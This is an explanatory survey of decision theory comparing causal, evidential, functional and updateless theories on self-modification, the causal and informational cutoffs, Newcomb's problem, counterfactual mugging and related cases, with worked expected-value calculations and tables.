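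*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* presents Son-of-EDT as a possible alternative to UDT, because it forms its commitments from everything the agent currently knows. It should do well on Newcomb-like problems that the agent anticipated, which the post treats as a reasonable standard. But an agent free to modify itself may do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and so bind its successor to poor credences. If it waits, its credences improve, but it gives up the commitments that made sense only while it was ignorant. The post also acknowledges that EDT does not "tile", meaning that an evidential agent would not in general build successors that follow EDT. Self-modification might produce a long series of increasingly strange policies.

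### When a modification is evidence

An evidential agent can make commitments that cover an earlier reading only if its later modification carries information about that reading. It carries none if the predictor looked only at something unrelated to whether the agent would modify itself, or if an engineer chooses which policy to install by a coin toss that is independent of what the predictor saw. In both cases Pₜ(*r* | π) equals Pₜ(*r*), so the evidential score equals the causal one.

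The agent's knowledge of itself may have the same effect. Philosophers developed this idea, the tickle defence, to protect EDT from cases like the smoking lesion. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) illustrates it with a tickle in your little finger that you feel if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have noticed the tickle, your choice of boxes gives you no further evidence about the money. In symbols, P(*r* | *a* and T) = P(*r* | T), where *a* is the act and T is the tickle.

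Few predictors leave such a sign. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent can always use its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires as a substitute, which he called a metatickle. He assumed that whatever allowed the predictor to forecast a rational agent's choice must influence that choice by shaping what the agent believes and wants. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has the evidence its act would have provided. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, reached a similar conclusion by considering the beliefs and desires an agent has when it finishes deliberating.

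Applied to self-modification, the defence removes much of what distinguishes Son-of-EDT. Suppose a predictor examined an agent on Monday and found it inclined to commit. On Wednesday the agent examines itself and finds the same inclination. If the predictor relied only on that inclination, the agent has now learned all it could about the forecast, and committing would give it no further evidence. It will then refuse to give up anything to make the commitment, as a causal agent would. The defence thus keeps the agent from acting on a spurious correlation, but it also restores the causal cutoff.

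It has less force when the earlier reading tracks the agent's final decision rather than just its inclination. In the copying example, the agent may know all its beliefs and desires, but the copy has them too and will match whichever policy the agent adopts. Until the agent settles on a policy, each of the two is still evidence of a different choice by the copy. Only knowing its own decision would remove that evidence, and by then the agent has nothing left to decide.

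Jeffrey's version goes furthest towards closing this gap, since it concerns the end of deliberation. Huttegger finds both Jeffrey's and Eells's accounts too vague about how an agent reaches that point. Brian Skyrms, a causal decision theorist, gave a more exact account. The agent starts with a probability that it will choose each act, treats that probability as evidence about the hidden state, recalculates what each act is worth, revises the probability, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Skyrms showed that the two theories still do not reliably come to agree. Huttegger gets much wider agreement by dropping one of the shared assumptions, and conflict then remains only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in what it does.

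The evidential score also fails when an agent is certain that it will not adopt π, because Pₜ(π) is then zero and Pₜ(*o* | π) is undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act a nonzero probability. Soares and Fallenstein think that a tiny probability can also cause problems. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Taking the best act would then be evidence that the agent had been damaged, so it might undervalue that act. For the same reason, a beneficial rewrite could look bad to an agent that thought it would adopt the rewrite only if it malfunctioned.

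### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". In the insurance example, the verdict is already in the insurer's files when the homeowner commits. A critic will say that she takes on a bill to receive good news about something she cannot affect, and that every approved owner would be better off without the bill. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar objection with Evidential Blackmail, in which an agent pays for evidence that a scandal has not happened. They argue that Eells's defence does not help in that case.

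An evidentialist can reply that the homeowner cannot choose approval without the bill. She can choose only whether to commit, and owners who commit do better on average. MacDermott and colleagues note that evidential agents likewise nearly always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires, while causal agents almost never do. The critic will answer, as Gibbard and Harper did, that getting rich does not show that someone chose well.

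Evidentialists also have a reply that depends less on who ends up richer. To estimate a policy's results, an evidential agent needs only to observe what similar agents did when facing the same problem and how they fared. MacDermott and colleagues count this as an advantage over FDT, whose followers need to know what would happen if every instance of their decision procedure gave a different output. Nobody yet knows how to find that out by observation or experiment.

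But records of other agents help only if the correlation in them still holds for an agent that knows what this one knows about itself. Perhaps careful people are more likely both to commit and to win approval. A homeowner who already knows she is careful should then ignore the gap between 90% and 20%, and on evidential grounds she should not commit. If the insurer instead predicted her decision itself, more accurately than she could by examining her own temperament, the gap remains and she should commit.

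## The updateless view: neither cutoff binds an agent that chooses from a prior

Causal and evidential agents both choose their commitments based on what they currently know. On the updateless view, a rational agent instead follows the policy that was best before it learned anything, even if it never had a chance to commit to that policy.

Suppose it is spring, the homeowner's house is standing, and she has never bound herself to anything. The $500 bill arrives from the insurer, which would have covered a fire only if it judged that she would pay. If she reasons causally or evidentially, she throws the bill away. If she is updateless, she chooses using the autumn odds, when a fire had a 1% chance. As long as the insurer's judgement depends on her policy, paying has an expected value of $1,505 by those odds and refusing has an expected value of zero, so she pays. She still believes that the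 house is standing, but she treats that fact as the successor of an owner who bound herself in autumn would, without having needed to make a decision in autumn.

### Acting as if bound

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies. They also credit Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) with applying it to an infinite decision problem. But those three did not go as far as the updateless view, because they defended standard decision theory even where it leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejected that defence and proposed that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it had the chance. His rule, cohesive decision theory, has a causal and an evidential version.

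In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. The agent's observations are then one possible input to a program, and the agent chooses what the program should return for that input.

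FDT treats observations in much the same way. A causal agent that observes *y* conditions on it, whereas an FDT agent imagines setting the output that its decision function gives for the input *y* and works out the consequences using probabilities that the observation has not changed. Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula ranks acts for one input at a time, but they prefer a version that ranks whole policies, which gives different answers in some problems with several agents.

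MacDermott and colleagues' main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They calculate that, with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000. An agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million, but takes it when box B is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A causal or evidential agent would bind itself to the second policy if it got the chance in time. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act can expect the same $990,010 without that chance.

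Yudkowsky and Soares regard this case as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, because in both, the agent gives up $1,000 after a predictor has done it a favour worth $1 million. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told.

They also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. Yet an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because it takes one box only if it cannot see what is inside. An FDT agent takes one box either way, so it has no use for the blindfold. In this example the argument works only against EDT. A causal agent would take both boxes even when blindfolded, so a blindfold put on after the prediction would not help it.

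Yudkowsky and Soares say these arguments have force because FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz accepts that people who take one transparent box usually end up richer, but still thinks taking both is rational because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more.

### Two changes and six theories

An agent has to make two changes to escape both cutoffs, and MacDermott and colleagues show how it can make one without the other. The first is to stop conditioning on its observations and rank whole policies instead of acts. The second is to replace physical causation with some other way of connecting its choice to the world.

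Let *a* be an act, *x* the agent's observation and π a policy. An ordinary evidential agent ranks acts by E[U | *a*, *x*], the expected utility given the act and the observation. A causal agent uses E[U | do(*a*), *x*], where "do" marks a causal intervention. The updateless versions are E[U | π] and E[U | do(π)], which omit *x*. A functional agent uses the same formulas as a causal one, but its graph also has arrows for logical dependence, such as the dependence between the two pocket calculators.

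This gives six theories. The verdicts below come from MacDermott and colleagues, who call a theory "updateful" if its followers condition on what they have observed. The last column lists the cutoffs each theory leaves in place.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | Cutoffs that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect | both |
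| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | informational |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate | informational |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | causal |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | neither |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | neither |

The transparent-boxes problem tests whether an agent still conditions on what it observes. Once the agent sees the million, any theory that conditions on that observation recommends taking both boxes, whatever kind of dependence the theory uses. The twin prisoner's dilemma tests which kind of dependence the agent uses, because the players observe nothing they could decline to condition on.

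Updateless CDT removes only the informational cutoff, so a homeowner who follows it pays in spring if her policy helped cause the insurer's judgement and refuses otherwise. Updateful FDT removes only the causal cutoff. A homeowner who follows it knows in spring that there was no fire, so she refuses regardless of how the insurer reached its judgement.

MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of updateful FDT, though they see a resemblance to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's argument that causal theorists should take one box. Updateful FDT agrees with EDT on all three problems in the table. The two would disagree on Evidential Blackmail, where paying is evidence against a scandal but does nothing to prevent one.

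An agent can escape the causal cutoff through either logical or evidential dependence, and it is not obvious which is better to use. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion, and it does not require a theory of how to discover logical dependence, which is still missing. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations*, Dai explains that he turned down co-authorship of the FDT paper because FDT relies on logical counterfactuals. He thinks these may be unnecessary if an agent can condition on its program's output as an evidential agent conditions on its act.

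### What the predictor read

Updateless CDT takes one box, as the table shows, but it would still pay in Retro Blackmail, as Soares and Fallenstein say.

In MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's forecast, because the predictor bases the forecast on a rule that is already in place. An agent that imagines having a different rule therefore imagines a different forecast, by ordinary causation.

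In Retro Blackmail, the researcher reads the code before the agent can rewrite itself. The rule the agent then adopts and the researcher's forecast both stem from the original code, but neither causes the other, just as with the twins. An updateless causal agent therefore gives the threat the same probability *q* whichever rule it considers. A rule of paying costs it 100*q* million dollars on average and a rule of refusing at least 150*q* million, so it adopts the rule of paying. Going back to earlier credences does not help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the result is the same for a causal counterfactual constructed at any time since the agent came into existence.

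If Newcomb's predictor had examined only earlier code from which the agent later produced its rule, updateless CDT would instead recommend taking both boxes. If the researcher's forecast had depended causally on the rule the agent was choosing, updateless CDT would instead recommend refusing to pay.

A strict causal theorist may object even to the original graph, because by the time the agent faces the boxes, nothing it does can affect which rule it had when the predictor looked. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the effects of different rules by randomly assigning rules to agents and recording how they fare. That experiment would have to assign the rules before the predictor looked, so it would measure the effects of the experimenter's choice. The agent in front of the boxes has to decide as though it were making that earlier choice itself.

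### Reasons to set aside a known fact

*Disentangling four motivations* examines what could lead an agent that did not start out updateless to become so. Acting updatelessly roughly means doing something that looks bad by the agent's current judgment. Committing early cannot be the reason to act this way if the agent already knew the relevant fact before it could commit.

The updateless view can require an agent to choose certain death, as the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case shows. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb in the left-hand box, would take the right-hand one. If it had predicted that the agent would take the left-hand box, it would not have put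 a bomb there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. On the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly costs $100. Unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, the updateless agent takes the left-hand box even though it can see the bomb.

Some defenders of FDT deny that their agents give anything up in such cases. Insofar as the driver in Parfit's desert is accurate, no traveller reaches town and then refuses to pay, so being safe in town and keeping the $1,000 is not an available outcome. This reply may work where what the agent sees depends on its policy. It does not work for the homeowner, because her house would be standing in spring whatever policy she had. She could refuse the bill without contradicting anything she knows, so she needs some other reason to pay.

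She might care what happens in other worlds. If she wants the version of herself whose house burned down to have $200,000, she has a reason to pay, even if she has always known that her own house survived. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare UDT to maximising the total welfare of all one's possible selves. According to *Disentangling four motivations*, such preferences can lead an evidential or functional agent to pay without any earlier commitment. They do not lead an orthodox causal agent to pay, because nothing it does in one world causes anything in another.

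This explains why some agents would pay, but it assumes they have unusual preferences. An agent that wants money only for itself, in the world it inhabits, has still found no reason to pay. Someone who believes the other worlds are real may find these preferences natural. Nesov tried to exclude that belief from counterfactual mugging by making the coin deterministic, so anyone who pays in that case for this reason has to care about a person who never existed.

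Another possible reason to pay is that the agent may be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. If so, the real coin landed heads, even though Omega tells the agent that it landed tails, and paying the $100 causes the agent's real counterpart to receive $10,000. An agent that cares as much about its counterpart's money as its own should pay if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 101. This reason applies even to a causal agent that has had no chance to commit, because the simulated payment causes the prize.

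But an agent that reasons this way has concluded that it does not know how the coin landed, so it is not setting aside a known fact. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that this is hard to reconcile with the stipulation that Omega is honest, since Omega would be telling the simulated agent something false. A predictor also does not need to run a full simulation. A coarse one that uses little compute might behave differently from the agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a predictor may work from a mental model or a set of notes. Omega could also simulate an agent that reasons in the same way but has different goals. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither has a reason to make sacrifices for the other, which is a problem mainly for causal agents.

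The agent also needs a rule for how likely it is to be one observer rather than another. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that one standard rule exposes evidential agents to bets that guarantee a loss, as happened to Briggs's Beauty, and another does the same to causal agents. The post considers this the most persuasive reason to prefer UDT. An updateless agent avoids these dubious probabilities because it evaluates what its policy would achieve across all the observers, without asking which one it is.

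The flaws in CDT and EDT do not show that a better theory must ignore known facts. People may come to the updateless view after rejecting CDT for recommending two boxes in Newcomb's problem and EDT for recommending paying in Evidential Blackmail, but updateful FDT avoids both results. The guaranteed losses are more relevant because they arise when an agent revises its credences based on where it finds itself. However, a commenter on the post doubts that the problem can be avoided, since anyone who forms credences must say how likely their own existence was under each hypothesis. The post leaves open whether updating can be saved.

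### Whose prior?

An agent that sets aside what it has learned needs other probabilities to choose by. The homeowner's policy of paying is worth having only if the prior probability of a fire is above about 0.25%. If she thought in autumn that the chance was 0.1%, the policy was worth about −$300, and an updateless owner with that prior doesn't pay the bill. Two updateless owners who know exactly the same things in spring can therefore disagree permanently about whether to pay, because one of them started with a higher probability of fire.

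The agent's initial credences, the obvious candidate for the prior, may have been poor. An agent that has always known the relevant fact also never had the ignorant credences that the view requires. It would have to choose from a hypothetical prior, and people could propose different ones. *Disentangling four motivations* treats the prior as one of UDT's free parameters and suggests settling such matters by asking what the agent would endorse given its current views. If the agent uses all its present knowledge to do this, it could choose a prior that assigns zero probability to a winter fire, which would bring back the informational cutoff.

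Demski and colleagues describe the prior of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible". The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has not had time to think. They hope an updateless agent would still act on better information in most situations, and use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show how.

The coin in this variant is biased, and the agent initially considers every degree of bias equally likely. Omega lets it watch several practice tosses. After the deciding toss, Omega either asks for $10 or, if the coin lands the other way, considers giving the agent $100. In one version, Omega bases the prize on whether the agent would pay after the practice tosses it actually saw. The best policy uses those tosses to estimate the chance of being asked to pay, and pays if that chance is below 10/11. In the other version, the chance of winning the prize equals the overall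 probability that the agent would pay, taken over every series of practice tosses it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of the practice tosses, as if the coin were fair.

So an updateless agent takes account of evidence to the extent that Omega's prediction does. Demski and colleagues state the point more generally with the formula

E(*u* | φ) = Σ *p*(*o* | φ) · E(*u* | φ, *o*),

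where φ says what the agent would do on making a certain observation, *u* is its utility, and the sum runs over everything it might observe. If φ has almost no effect on how likely each observation is, or on how well things go after any of the others, only one term matters to the choice. The agent then acts just as it would if it had updated.

This keeps a bad prior from spoiling everyday choices, where nobody rewards the agent for what it would have done in other circumstances. It does not settle which prior the agent should use when somebody does offer such rewards. Demski and colleagues also say they do not yet know how to get the same result when the agent's beliefs change because it has thought for longer, rather than because it has seen something new.

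### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

A causal agent that expects to meet predictors wants to replace its decision procedure. Demski and colleagues examine when an updateless agent would keep its procedure.

In UDT 1.1, a version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. The earlier version, UDT 1.0, also uses the prior but chooses the response to each observation separately, so an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then has its memory erased and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies and presses green twice.

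In a fair problem, where only behaviour counts, a UDT 1.1 agent provably never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. This is because any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then behaves as the modified agent would have. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles every decision in one enormous calculation. No real agent could do that, and one that did would have no later decisions to trust.

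UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, since the agent leaves later decisions until they arise. One proof assumes that the agent has no coordination problems of the red-and-green kind, which Demski and colleagues admit comes close to assuming that its decisions are good. Another assumes that the agent knows it will follow UDT 1.0 but not what it will choose. This proof covers only modifications that change a single response and cannot force further modifications, and it still needs assumptions about coordination. The agent must also be able to value its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present all these results as preliminary sketches.

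If the results hold up, an updateless agent, unlike Son-of-CDT, has no special date on which its standard of choice became fixed. But it judges every rewrite by its own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior would be just as content to stay as it is. The proofs also start from an agent that is already updateless, so they give a causal or evidential agent no reason to become updateless.

### Loyalty to a past self

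A recent reworking of these theories is meant to provide a motive for updateless choices without implying that such choices are rational. On this view, decision theory covers which acts are rational, while a separate theory of commitment covers how people can bind their future selves to act otherwise. A person resolves, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She keeps the resolution out of loyalty to her past self, much as someone might get up early because she decided to the night before. In MacAskill's case, she would take the box with the bomb while agreeing that doing so was irrational.

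Although the resolution covers only commitments that would have been good to make, on the day the homeowner makes it, she will judge it worth extending to only some of them. Advocates reply that the causal cutoff hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves precisely enough. But the informational cutoff remains. If she first thinks of making the resolution in spring, after the bill has arrived, including that bill will cost her $500 and bring her nothing.

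She might include it anyway if she already cared about being loyal to her autumn self, who did not know whether the house would burn and would have wanted the bill paid. An agent that had always known there would be no fire would have no such earlier self to be loyal to.

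## Counterfactual mugging: the case where the cutoffs separate fully

The homeowner and her insurer are in a version of counterfactual mugging, with a fire in place of the coin toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an agent that would pay $100 on tails gets $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing.

This case can separate the two cutoffs because the coin does not depend on Omega's prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot learn what the predictor put in the box until the predictor has made a forecast. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can learn how the coin fell before or after Omega examines the agent. By the time the agent rewrites itself, it may have passed either cutoff alone, both, or neither.

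### Four orders of events

Suppose Omega predicts perfectly what the agent would do on hearing tails, and the agent cares only about its own money. The table shows how much each agent expects to gain or lose by adopting a policy of paying instead of refusing. The causal and evidential agents use their credences at the time of modification. The updateless agent, which follows UDT, needs no modification and uses a prior on which the coin is fair.

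| Coin, at modification | Omega's reading | Son-of-CDT | Son-of-EDT | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not known | still to come | pays (+$4,950) | pays (+$4,950) | pays (+$4,950) |
| not known | past | refuses (−$50) | pays (+$4,950) | pays (+$4,950) |
| known to be tails | still to come | refuses (−$100) | refuses (−$100) | pays (+$4,950) |
| known to be tails | past | refuses (−$100) | refuses (−$100) | pays (+$4,950) |

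Causal and evidential agents both commit to paying if they modify themselves before they learn how the coin landed and before Omega reads their program. The causal agent does so because its new program will cause Omega to make a favourable prediction, and the evidential agent does so because committing is evidence of one. If Omega later announces tails, both successors pay $100 and get nothing in return. Neither agent needs to have heard of Omega when it modifies itself, because a meta-commitment also covers games the agent doesn't know about.

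Suppose Omega examined the agent last week, and the agent rewrites itself today without knowing how the coin landed. A causal agent holds the prediction fixed, so it sees the commitment only as an even chance of losing $100. An evidential agent expects a perfect predictor to have foreseen the rewrite, so it values the commitment at $4,950. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* gives these same verdicts. Omega predicted both agents correctly, so the causal agent, which turns the commitment down, gets nothing on heads.

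If the agent knows the coin landed tails but Omega has not yet read it, the agent sees no benefit in influencing what Omega finds, even if it could. A favorable prediction earns money only if the coin landed heads, and the agent gives heads zero probability. Causal and evidential agents therefore both see paying as a certain loss of $100.

**Tails known, reading past.** A causal agent now has two sufficient reasons to refuse. An evidential agent refuses only because it knows the coin landed tails. Nesov's own story belongs in one of the two rows where the agent knows the result, and both agents refuse in either row.

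The updateless agent pays in every row because it still weighs heads and tails equally after hearing the result, and it treats its choice as determining what Omega predicts. An agent that follows updateless CDT does only the first, so it would refuse to pay if Omega had read only its earlier code.

### How much doubt is enough

The table covers only cases where the agent is certain, but an agent may have a strong suspicion about the coin or may not know whether Omega has looked yet. The general condition below is original to this report.

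Let *p* be the agent's credence in heads when it modifies itself. Let *f*₁ be the probability of a favourable prediction if it adopts paying, and *f*₀ the probability if it adopts refusing, each as its own theory calculates them. Adopting paying is then worth

*p* × *f*₁ × 10,000 − (1 − *p*) × 100,

and adopting refusing is worth *p* × *f*₀ × 10,000. Write *r* for the difference *f*₁ − *f*₀, which is how much adopting the policy raises the chance of a favourable prediction. The agent should adopt paying if

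*p* × *r* × 10,000 > (1 − *p*) × 100.

This assumes that the agent's choice of policy gives it no evidence about the coin, and that Omega's prediction does not depend on how the coin lands.

The informational cutoff acts through *p* and the causal cutoff through *r*. For a causal agent facing a perfect predictor, *r* is the probability that the reading is still to come, because adopting paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction from 0 to 1 if the reading is still to come and changes nothing otherwise. For an evidential agent, suppose Omega is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers. Then *f*₁ is *q* and *f*₀ is 1 − *q*, so *r* is 2*q* − 1. The date of the reading doesn't affect *r*, as long as the modification is as good evidence about an earlier reading as about a later one. For a causal agent facing the same fallible Omega, *r* is 2*q* − 1 multiplied by its probability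 that the reading is still to come.

With *r* = 1, the agent should commit to paying if *p* is above 1/101, or just under 1%. If the coin is fair and the agent hasn't heard the result, it should commit if *r* is above 0.01. For an evidential agent, this means committing if Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. As the agent becomes more confident of tails, it needs a larger *r*.

| Credence in heads | *r* must be above | Accuracy an evidential agent needs |
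|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 54.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.5% |

The condition matches the 10/11 threshold that Demski and colleagues derive for their biased coin. With $10 at risk, $100 to win and *r* = 1, the agent should pay if its chance of winning is above 1/11.

Both cutoffs therefore affect an agent's choices by degree. This holds for the causal cutoff because, although no rewrite can change a reading that has already happened, the agent may not know whether one has. A causal agent that is 98% sure Omega has already looked should still commit if the coin is fair, because the commitment is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. If it expects Omega to say when the reading took place, it can do better by committing to pay only when the reading came after the rewrite.

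*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the value of 0.5 for *p* in Nesov's calculation came from, and points out that Omega told the agent the coin was fair. Someone who only reads about the problem can treat heads and tails as equally likely, but an agent that hears about the coin and its result at the same time may never have had a credence of 0.5 in either outcome.

The condition also leaves out anybody who rewards refusal. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, with probability *n* that it is No-mega. Committing to pay Omega then gains (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and loses *n* × $10,000, so it is worthwhile only if *n* is below about 0.33. Another commenter replies that once Omega has appeared, its existence is certain and No-mega is still very unlikely. But No-mega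 pays people for what they would have done if they had met Omega, so a policy of paying Omega can cost an agent money even if Omega never appears. The decision to commit therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks each of them is when it commits.

### Which agent does Omega read?

The table's third row, in which the agent knows the result and Omega has not yet looked, is ambiguous. Omega needs a prediction only if the coin landed heads. But if the agent hears the result before it can rewrite itself, then on heads Omega faces an agent that has already heard "heads". A causal agent in that position will adopt a policy of paying on tails, because it is certain it will never have to pay and the policy may win it $10,000. If the coin had landed tails, the same agent would have refused to adopt the policy.

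Suppose that on heads Omega reads the program in front of it and works out what that program would do if told "tails". An agent that hears heads can first rewrite itself into a program that would pay, so Omega awards the prize. On tails the agent makes no such change and keeps its $100. It averages $5,000, which is $50 more than an agent that committed before the toss. An updateless agent's best policy would also be to rewrite itself into a payer on hearing heads and to refuse on hearing tails, so the entry "pays" in its column would be wrong. No agent would lose money by hearing the result early.

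But this Omega gives the prize to an agent that would have kept its money on tails. Nesov says that Omega can predict what the agent would do if asked for the $100, even if Omega never asks. To do that, Omega has to start from the agent as it was before it heard the result, imagine it hearing "tails", and work out whether it would then have rewritten itself. A causal or evidential agent would not have, so Omega awards it nothing on heads, whatever the agent has since written into its program. Agents that wait for the result get nothing either way, and the updateless agent is right to pay. The table assumes an Omega that predicts in this way.

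This also changes what counts as the reading time, which is in effect the last moment before the two possible histories diverge. Omega may examine the agent long after the rewrite, but if it reconstructs what the agent would have done on tails, a rewrite made after hearing heads cannot affect the prediction. A causal agent that has heard heads therefore faces the causal cutoff even though Omega has not yet examined it. An agent that rewrites itself before the histories diverge avoids this problem, because the same program will hear the result whichever way the coin falls.

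News that doesn't settle the toss isolates the informational cutoff more cleanly. Suppose the agent learns before it modifies itself that the coin is weighted and lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses. It learns this whichever way the coin will fall, so Omega has only one rewritten program to read. The rewrite would cause whatever Omega finds, but *p* is 0.001, well below 1/101, so the agent commits to refusing. An updateless agent also refuses if Omega takes the weighting as given, but pays if Omega averages over weightings that come out fair overall, as with the practice tosses that Demski and colleagues describe. A complete description of counterfactual mugging must therefore specify what Omega holds fixed when it imagines tails.

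### Agents born into the case

*Disentangling four motivations* describes an agent as "born into" the problem if Omega announces tails before the agent has made any commitment. *p* is then zero, so the left side of the condition is zero however accurate Omega is and however large the prize. An argument for paying has to replace *p* with some other probability or change what the agent believes or cares about, for example by supposing that it cares about other possible worlds or suspects it is a simulation. Paying is harder to justify for an agent that wants money only for itself and is sure that it is real.

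A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent offered the chance today to become one that will pay tomorrow should accept. The commenter concludes that there is no point in studying theories under which agents don't pay, because an AI wouldn't keep them for long. This is a good argument for committing before the result of the coin flip is known. But an agent that starts out already facing the problem never had that chance, and would turn it down if offered it after hearing tails.

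Another argument, from the discussion of Nesov's post, appeals to regret. If Omega were about to tell you that the coin landed heads, and that you would have won $10,000 had you been the sort of person who pays, you would wish you were that sort of person. Being that sort of person just means paying when the coin lands tails and Omega asks. A sceptic in the same discussion replies that the two scenarios are no longer equally likely, since Omega has already said which one is real.

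The sceptic's reply applies to dispositions as well as acts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes this point about MacAskill's "Global CDT", which uses causal reasoning to evaluate personalities, dispositions and rules along with acts. Suppose the coin is deterministic and the agent has learned that it landed tails. If the agent now asks which disposition is best to have, it gives the heads outcome no weight, and a disposition to pay looks as wasteful as paying. To get a different answer, it has to evaluate the disposition as if it did not know how the coin landed.

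A more familiar case may make paying seem less strange. One commenter describes a lottery company that comes to your house while you are out. It has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Others in the discussion say you should pay him back, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have a long friendship with Bob and will want him to do such things again, while Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again. Unlike Omega, Bob has also lost $100 on your behalf.

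A stronger argument comes from a symmetrical version of the game, which *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes and then modifies. Whichever way the coin falls, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin fallen the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This is awkward for anyone who says that an agent should care only about the result it has seen, because such an agent refuses to pay and ends up worse off whichever way the coin falls.

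It is less clear that the argument carries over to Nesov's game. An evidential agent could pay in the symmetrical version without being updateless, because paying on heads is evidence that it would also have paid on tails, and it collects its prize in the world it knows it is in. In Nesov's game, the agent that pays on tails never collects anything. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems on similar lines. In "all-upside" problems, an agent that decides updatelessly does better in the situation it is in. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", since the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether they outweigh the cost depends entirely on the prior. A commenter objects that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of problem. On this account, the two kinds differ because the agent's choice in an all-upside problem can rule out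 the situation it seems to be in, while in counterfactual mugging the agent that hears tails exists whatever it does.

The choice of prior is also open to objection. One commenter on Nesov's post asks which facts an updateless agent should set aside. If it sets aside everything, it should reason from a time when it didn't know whether it would meet Omega or No-mega, and it may then have no reason to favour paying. If it sets aside nothing, it knows that the coin landed tails. The usual calculation takes Omega's existence as given but treats the result of the coin as open. The reply in the discussion is that an updateless policy can still respond to what the agent sees, and that Omega's appearance doesn't make it likely that No-mega is watching too. This reply helps if the agent's prior made Omega more likely than No-mega.

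In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the idea that an agent should be bound by what its earlier self would have wanted. He relies on the philosopher Brian Hedden's notion of time-slice rationality, which treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers. The two mostly share values but have different evidence, and neither has authority over the other. The earlier self should bind the later one if she can. But if she only formed an intention, the later self has no duty to carry it out, just as announcing that you support a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

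DiGiovanni applies this to a question the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks about Parfit's hitchhiker. If the traveller would have been glad to fit herself with a device that punished her for not paying, why not skip the device and just pay? DiGiovanni compares her to a mother who values her child's survival as much as the child does, and who finds the rescued child in town with the driver. The driver, frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Since the child is already safe, nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it.

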